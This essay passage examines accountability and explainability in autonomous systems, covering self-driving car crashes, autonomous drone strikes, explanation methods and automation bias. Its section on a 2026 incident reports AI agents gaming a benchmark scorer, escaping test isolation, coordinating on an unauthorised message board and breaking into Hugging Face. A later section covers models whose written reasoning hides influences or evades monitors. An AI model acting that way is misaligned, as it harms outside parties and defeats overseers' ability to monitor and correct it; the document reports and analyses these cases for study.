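On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself, and an employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

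With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was coming, but then delayed braking for a second. Uber's engineers had added this delay to keep the car from braking hard for dangers that were not there, and they relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. Hard braking without the delay would have roughly halved the speed of the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

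The delay was a deliberate trade-off between false alarms and late braking. It surprised the public, but the engineers could have predicted what the car would do once it detected an emergency. They could also have foreseen that a person with little to do for hours might stop paying attention. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had recently gone from two employees in each car to one, and the NTSB found that the company rarely checked the recordings that would have shown what its drivers were doing.

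Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash but also criticised Uber's safety management, its supervision of its drivers and Arizona's oversight of testing.

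The case comes close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was careless, and it is reasonable to hold her accountable for that. But she had no say in the one-second delay or in the decision to leave her alone in the car, and the people who made those decisions faced no charges.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

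Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to pull over after some types of collision and to stay where it was after others. Pulling over was meant to improve safety, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor collision may cause another. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to analyse the crash, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

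Exponent also found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because the software treated a difference in speed between one wheel and the others as a mechanical fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking.

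The car would presumably have stayed still if its software had perceived the scene correctly. This makes the dragging a failure of perception, even though it looked like a callous decision. But the engineers had also made the car's response depend on classifying the collision correctly, and had not required the car to locate the person before moving. A rule to stay still when it could not locate a pedestrian would have protected the woman despite the misclassification.

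Ordinary driving might not have revealed the problem for a long time. When Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a person at the wheel. They would have had a 61% chance of covering that distance without such a crash at the higher rate, and a 95% chance at the lower rate. A test with a dummy under the car might have exposed the fault in a day, but someone would have had to think of running it.

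Cruise got into more trouble for what it told regulators than for the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, citing both safety and misleading information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay:

- $112,500 to settle a case in which California's utilities regulator accused it of withholding information about the crash;
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, for leaving the dragging out of crash reports;
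- $500,000 as a criminal fine, after it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives the following month. The press reported that it settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, several times the combined fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

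### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The models ran as software agents in test environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

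Early accounts suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The outside investigation in August gave a different picture. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. One of the three summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), writing that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer, the software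 that marks the test, to accept the cheats. About 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and METR reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

An example with invented numbers shows why this made sense under the scoring. Suppose an agent can solve 30 of 100 tasks honestly, or submit a cheat for all 100 that the scorer may reject. Cheating earns a higher score if the scorer accepts more than 30% of the cheats. Anything the agent learns about the scorer can then help it score higher, and a benchmark that counts only accepted solutions deducts no points for getting that information from another company's computers.

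Nobody has found a calculation like this inside the model. The tendency to chase high scores presumably came from earlier training, because a test score does not by itself train a model. Someone who knew the scoring rules could have expected cheating, but could not have predicted which agents would join in. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an agent that declined to take part after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious.

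OpenAI had warnings besides the scoring rules. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, says the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By July, this kind of behaviour should not have surprised OpenAI, though the particular target may have.

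OpenAI's technical report of 26 August states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI already had the means to notice the attack, but it also makes the company's position worse, because it had tested a highly capable model without those safeguards. According to the programmer Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

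Most of what is known about the warning signs comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions from their account, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Outsiders can use the account to judge what the agents did that week, but not to establish who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, which matters more for deciding whether anyone was negligent.

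METR has called for independent investigations into what caused the most serious of these incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported similar cases of its own. A LessWrong commenter wanted to go further and give investigators the same kind of access as the NTSB has after a crash. The comparison is a good one, because a public body could examine the software, the driver's behaviour and the company's management after the Tempe crash, whereas the company under investigation for the Hugging Face breach chose the dates.

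OpenAI said it would strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor its agents' reasoning and change how it trains its models. It also paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. There is no known fine or criminal charge over the breach.

### The Ukrainian test with ten drones

On 10 June 2026, news outlets reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without a person choosing the targets. The source of the story, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, was describing a test from about two years earlier, though some later accounts can give the impression that it happened in June. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, and *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*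 (Tom's Hardware) also gives 2024.

The best estimate for the date of the test is the middle of 2024, but nobody has published an exact date. One statement in Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* fits this poorly. Kokhanovskyy says there that a Ukrainian unit ran the test during counteroffensive operations, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. However, Chasiv Yar was on the front line in 2024, and he could have meant a local counterattack.

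Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which draws on the magazine New Scientist, gives the most detailed account of the test. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front in about ten minutes, then searched it in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. The operators could neither see video from the drones nor intervene. Afterwards, the unit sent human-piloted drones to inspect the area and found that the attack had hit a few soldiers and a truck.

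No independent investigator has established any of this. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, there is no footage of the attack, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He also makes drones, so he has a commercial reason to describe them as effective. Even if the test took place as he says, the finding that these drones killed the soldiers is an inference from what the operators of the piloted drones saw later. On a busy front, something else could have caused some of the damage.

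If the story is true, the drones did not act unexpectedly. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead", which is apparently what the unit wanted. The operators could not have known which soldier a drone would hit, but they chose the area and accepted that the drones would attack whatever they recognised there. It is unknown how well the drones could tell a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender. Any such mistake would have been the predictable result of sending them to attack everything they found.

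According to Kokhanovskyy, the army did not use the method more widely because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The ministry says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a person still makes the decision to strike. Nobody is known to have investigated whether the test broke the rules. Kokhanovskyy says officials are discussing whether to relax them.

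### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for the attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone exploded there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap attack aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it and found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Its computer was not encrypted, so the specialists could see stored images of the terrain, which would let it stay on course. They also said its code showed which kinds of target it had been trained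 to recognise and attack.

The finding that nobody was steering the drone at the end is therefore well supported, although all the specialists were Ukrainian. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two drones of this type, but the article does not show the one that killed the three people. Many pilots in this war control drones through long fibre-optic cables, which need no antenna, but investigators would probably have noticed the cable or its spool.

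The software's choice in its last seconds can only be inferred. The specialists believe that a person programs this kind of drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picks an object there to hit. The Insider writes that the system had "reportedly" been trained to recognise propane tanks. In its account, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached its target. Nobody has published a record showing that the software had selected a tank, or explained why the drone hit the building. It could have misjudged the distance, reacted too slowly or met a gust of wind.

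Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That description makes the operators sound more remote from the deaths than they were. They chose the petrol station as well as the category, and anyone who sends explosives to a city petrol station's fuel tanks can foresee that people nearby may die. The drone killed these people by missing the tanks, but it might well have killed more if it had hit one.

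The wider danger was also publicly known. Three days before the attack, Levytska (2026) reported in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* that an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister had warned about these drones. Ukrainian officials believe Russia had been testing them around the city since May. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a person in the loop. No one is known to have been charged over the deaths.

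### Sorting the cases

In the table below, "new weighing of risk" describes surprises like the medicine drone's flight over the road, and "badly set goal" describes surprises like its flight beside the airliner. "Wrong perception" means the system would have acted differently with correct information. "Human error" covers mistakes by the people who designed, supervised or launched the system.

| Case | Main cause | What else contributed | Who answered for it |
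|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Wrong perception | Human error: criteria too broad | Nobody known to have stood trial |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong perception | Human error: launchers made ready in automatic mode | Nobody known to have stood trial |
| Uber, 2018 | Wrong perception and human error | A deliberate one-second delay in braking | The safety driver, on probation; Uber settled with the family |
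| Cruise, 2023 | Wrong perception | A rule to pull over that relied on it | Cruise, through fines, lost permits and a settlement; executives lost their jobs |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Badly set goal | Human error: missed warnings, reduced safeguards | OpenAI paused some training; Senate inquiry |
| Ukrainian test, about 2024 | None: the drones reportedly did what the unit wanted | Unknown | Nobody known |
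| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unknown for the crash into the building | A deliberate human choice to attack a petrol station | Nobody known |

None of these is a confirmed case of a battlefield weapon causing harm by weighing risk in a new way, and no such case has turned up elsewhere. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made drone might have attacked on its own in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths, and no public evidence shows how its software chose what to attack. On the evidence so far, autonomous weapons have killed people through errors in perception, through human mistakes and by doing roughly what someone sent them to do.

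The Hugging Face breach is the case most like the medicine drone's flight beside the airliner. The agents found a way to raise their score that their developers had not intended, and the harm to another company apparently counted for little or nothing. If leaving out a harm is treated as a way of weighing risk, the breach could go in the first category. It would still come from a computer test rather than a battlefield, although it affected people outside the test.

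The lack of a battlefield case is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most weapons that select their own targets have followed fairly simple rules, so they have had little opportunity to make a new trade-off. Evidence is also easy to lose. Exponent could reconstruct the Cruise crash because the car had kept its data, but weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal. If a drone calculated a strange route and was lost, the army would probably blame jamming or enemy fire and might never learn that the drone had chosen the route itself.

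## Whether commanders can understand the calculation

An army that lost a drone on a strange route would learn more if the software had sent back its reason for choosing that route. Many people also want weapons to supply explanations before an attack, so that a commander can judge the machine's choice and fairly take responsibility for it. Others think a commander needs to know only the conditions under which the weapon works and those under which it fails.

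### What the commander receives

A commander might receive the numbers behind a choice, a simplified reason that software produces afterwards, or a record of when the system has proved reliable. For the medicine drone's flight beside an airliner, the numbers are the 1% chance of losing the drone and the penalties that made this route score better than waiting. A commander who knows that the gunners have changed their habits can see that the 1% is out of date and cancel the flight. The missing penalty for harm to the passengers is harder to notice, because none of the numbers refer to them.

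Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, warned a House of Lords committee against trusting a result just because the arithmetic is correct. She had tested an image classifier that mistook a cat for a dog, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. When a peer admitted to recently mistaking a dog for a cat, she replied that the peer hadn't shot it. She feared that if a weapon killed civilians, its report would amount to "look at the maths".

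A simplified reason might read "chose the route where gunners seldom fire". A commander can understand this in seconds and decide whether to let the flight continue, but the reason leaves out the airliner. A record such as the drone's test report shows how often the drone flew beside airliners near an airport. The report doesn't explain why the drone did this, but the commander can read it before launch and decide to keep the drone away from airports. There is no route to explain until after launch, and if the drone then flies out of contact, any explanation will come too late for the commander to stop it.

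### The case for requiring explanations

*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that using fully opaque AI in weapons could violate international humanitarian law. The law does not regulate opaque software directly, but many of its duties depend on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do and explain what it did. The article urges states to make weapons software interpretable during development, while accepting that this may somewhat reduce performance.

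It also warns against examining only the software that picks targets, because navigation software can determine an attack's outcome. If an armed version of the drone flew beside an airliner, the airliner might appear in an explanation of the drone's route but would not appear in an explanation of its targeting.

Explanations also help settle who is to blame, because they show what a commander knew at launch and whether the maker told the truth. This is a reason to keep them on file even if they don't improve decisions.

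Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, makes a broader argument about what he calls an "intention gap" in his 2026 essay *Why having 'humans in the loop' in an AI war is an illusion*. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to the essay, summarises the problem as an AI system's calculations going beyond what its overseer can grasp in the time before an attack. Maoz thinks human oversight may therefore be more of an illusion than a safeguard. He wants more research into how AI systems work internally, using methods borrowed from the study of human intentions.

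The medicine drone has a gap of this kind, because a commander who approves a fast, safe delivery does not know that the drone will use airline passengers as cover. But an engineer could close much of that gap by reading the cost function, without a theory of intentions. Maoz's worry applies better to large trained models, which have no such list of costs to read.

### The case against requiring them

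The reply to Maoz supports research into the workings of AI but argues that commanders need not understand them. A naval officer can order a Tomahawk missile strike without understanding the guidance algorithm, but she has to know how well the missile performs, how it fails and what rules govern its use. The reply calls for developers to test each part of a military AI system in conditions like those of deployment, publish the error rates, and show that the part performs better than the people who now do the job.

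The reply's main example is the American strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran and killed over a hundred children. According to the US military's preliminary findings, the strike relied on outdated intelligence. The reply suggests that a simple program to flag old data might have prevented it. This is plausible, but the reply also assumes that an AI model helped select the school, and it cites only evidence that American forces used AI tools to process intelligence during the campaign.

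The comparison with the Tomahawk is less convincing for a drone that plans its own route, because people plan the Tomahawk's. The drone's record therefore covers only the kinds of places where it has flown. To judge whether that record applies somewhere new, a commander needs some idea of why the drone chose its earlier routes.

Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher, is also sceptical in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, a 2024 article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. He argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the demand for explainable AI is irrelevant to them, and that most of the others use AI simple enough to explain easily. For the few that are opaque, explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair them. Officers in the field have less use for explanations, and may trust a machine too much because it provides them. Wood does not oppose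 explainable AI, but he thinks it matters far less than how well people and machines work together.

He is probably right that engineers benefit most from an explanation. An engineer who learned that airliners make a route more attractive could correct the cost function for every drone, while a commander could only cancel a flight or restrict where the drone goes. But cancelling one flight may save an airliner, so a commander who will read the explanation correctly should still get it. States have not settled the matter, since the UN expert group dropped explainability from its text in September 2026.

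### How an explanation can mislead

One way to explain an opaque system is to change its inputs and see how its output changes. A well-known method called LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, works like this. Suppose the drone's software gave the route beside the airliner a cost of 1 on a day when the guns were active, and an officer wants to know why. The method then:

1. makes altered copies of the situation, removing the airliner, the guns or both;
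2. runs the drone's software on each copy and records the cost of the route;
3. gives less weight to copies that differ more from the real situation, here by halving the weight for each change;
4. finds the simple formula that best fits the results, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

With invented costs for the altered copies, the best-fitting formula starts at 4, subtracts 6 if an airliner is present and adds 4 if the guns are active.

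| Situation | Cost from the drone's software | Weight | Cost from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and active guns (the real case) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Active guns only | 10 | 1/2 | 8 |
| Airliner only | 0 | 1/2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 | 4 |

The officer therefore reads that the airliner lowered the route's cost by 6 and the guns raised it by 4. This is useful because it shows that the airliner made the route more attractive, but it is partly wrong. When the guns are silent, the airliner makes no difference to the software, yet the formula still subtracts 6 for it. An officer who relied on the formula might cancel a harmless drone flight after the guns had gone, expecting the drone to seek out an airliner.

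The formula also doesn't show why the airliner affects the result. The officer might suppose that the drone prefers airline routes because they are free of power lines, and approve the flight. The numbers are as consistent with this explanation as with the true one.

A dishonest maker could also exploit the method. The altered copies often describe situations that would never occur, so software can detect them and behave differently during testing. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this by building a program that predicted reoffending from race but switched to an unrelated factor on the altered copies. LIME listed that factor as the main reason for the program's predictions.

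### How people treat a machine's advice

Even a correct explanation helps only if people use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

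Participants had to decide whether a picture showed a friendly or an enemy military aircraft. After five practice rounds they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right.

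People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice would agree with them about half the time, so they may have switched to the algorithm's answer in nearly half of the disagreements. Knowing a little about AI made people more likely to follow the algorithm. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. The last figure is uncertain because few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

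Participants had averaged 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, so changing their answers to follow a well-tested adviser would have been sensible. But describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. This suggests that a record of reliability may have little influence on people's decisions, although a detailed record might have more effect than a single sentence.

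Experience with AI may help. Among people with low confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using the advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Those with more background may have differed in other ways, so the result does not prove that a training course would have the same effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which includes cases from army and navy air defence, recommends changes to system design and procedures as well as training.

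In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues found even more deference in simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants reversed their decisions in most cases when a robot disagreed with them at random.

Neither study tested whether an explanation would have helped. Civilian experiments have had mixed results. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance in a maze task, provided checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. By that logic, a map showing the airliner beside the drone's route might help an officer more than a list of weights.

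There is less evidence from soldiers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed fellow officers about their trust in AI, but attitude surveys do not measure how well officers catch a machine's errors. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people who have to keep up with fast systems will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI or change the system's settings without permission.

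### Measuring what the person adds

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares the person who approves a machine's decision to a signature on a document, legally traceable but irrelevant to what was decided. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how close a person is to this position:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

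Z is the outcome, such as whether the weapon attacks, and Y is everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome where yes has probability p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows Y. A score of 0 means the machine fixed the outcome, and a score of 1 means the outcome was independent of the machine.

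Suppose a machine examines 100 objects and recommends attacking 20 of them. The operator can refuse a recommendation but cannot add targets, and refuses one after looking at a live video, so there are 19 attacks. With p at 0.19, H(Z) is about 0.70. If Y is the recommendation alone, no uncertainty remains about the 80 objects that the machine ruled out. The operator refuses 5% of the other 20, which gives an entropy of 0.29 for each. Averaged over all 100 objects, the remaining uncertainty is 0.057, or about 8% of H(Z).

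Douer and Meyer calculate the score for an ideal operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and has no time limit. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. If the machine is three times as good, the share is close to zero. Adding a person to approve attacks may then change very little. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a system sometimes works worse with a person in the loop.

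The operator's share rises if the operator and the machine's designers value outcomes very differently. Even when the machine is three times as good, the share can grow from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because a rational operator will not follow advice based on priorities different from their own. This only happens if the operator knows that the priorities differ, which is a good reason to show commanders the cost function, even if they never see an explanation of a particular choice.

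The score does not measure how good the operator's judgement is. An operator who tossed a coin over each of the 20 recommendations would score 43%, five times the score of the operator who watched the video. An operator who read the machine's explanations carefully and refused every route that used an airliner as cover would score zero if Y included those explanations. This is because anyone who knew Y and the operator's rule could predict every refusal. The measure also leaves out the commander who decided to switch the machine on, whose choice may matter more than anything the operator does.

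The model is more useful for showing the value of information the machine lacks. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Petrov had no explanation of the computer's error, but he knew that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only a few missiles, and he distrusted the new system.

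### Systems that reason in words

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not describe how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like the explanation a commander would want, in plain language and available at once.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint.

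A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that when a harmful task was hard enough to require written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor unless they had considerable help. Written reasoning may therefore reveal more about a complicated plan than about a quick judgement of whether a vehicle is a tank.

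In Touchent's 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike far more often when told to reason in English than in Japanese. An officer who read only the English reasoning might find it persuasive and could not tell that a change of language would probably have reversed the recommendation. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that commanders may act on a model's output because it is coherent instead of checking it against events on the ground.

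Investigators can still learn a lot from a system's written reasoning after an incident, as they did from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, so written reasoning may become less useful.

### A test with officers

An experiment could show whether explanations lead to better decisions. Researchers would give officers a series of simulated missions, some endangering bystanders, and ask them to launch or abort each one. They would randomly assign each officer to see either the plan alone or the plan with one kind of explanation, which could be the numbers behind it, a simplified reason or a test record. Officers would have ten minutes for some decisions and ten seconds for others. Some explanations would be plausible but wrong, as some will be in real operations.

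The researchers would have to count both the dangerous missions that officers aborted and the safe ones they launched, because an officer who aborted every mission would never launch a dangerous one. If an explanation raised the share of correct decisions from 60% to 70%, an experiment with about 350 officers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if each officer made only one decision.

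If officers given explanations aborted more of the dangerous missions and still launched the safe ones, even with ten seconds to decide, the case for requiring explanations would be strong. If they approved more missions of both kinds, Wood's worry about misplaced trust would be justified, and armies should send the explanations to engineers and give commanders the test records. If explanations improved decisions only when officers had ten minutes, they would be useful for planning a mission but could not be relied on to stop a bad attack already under way.
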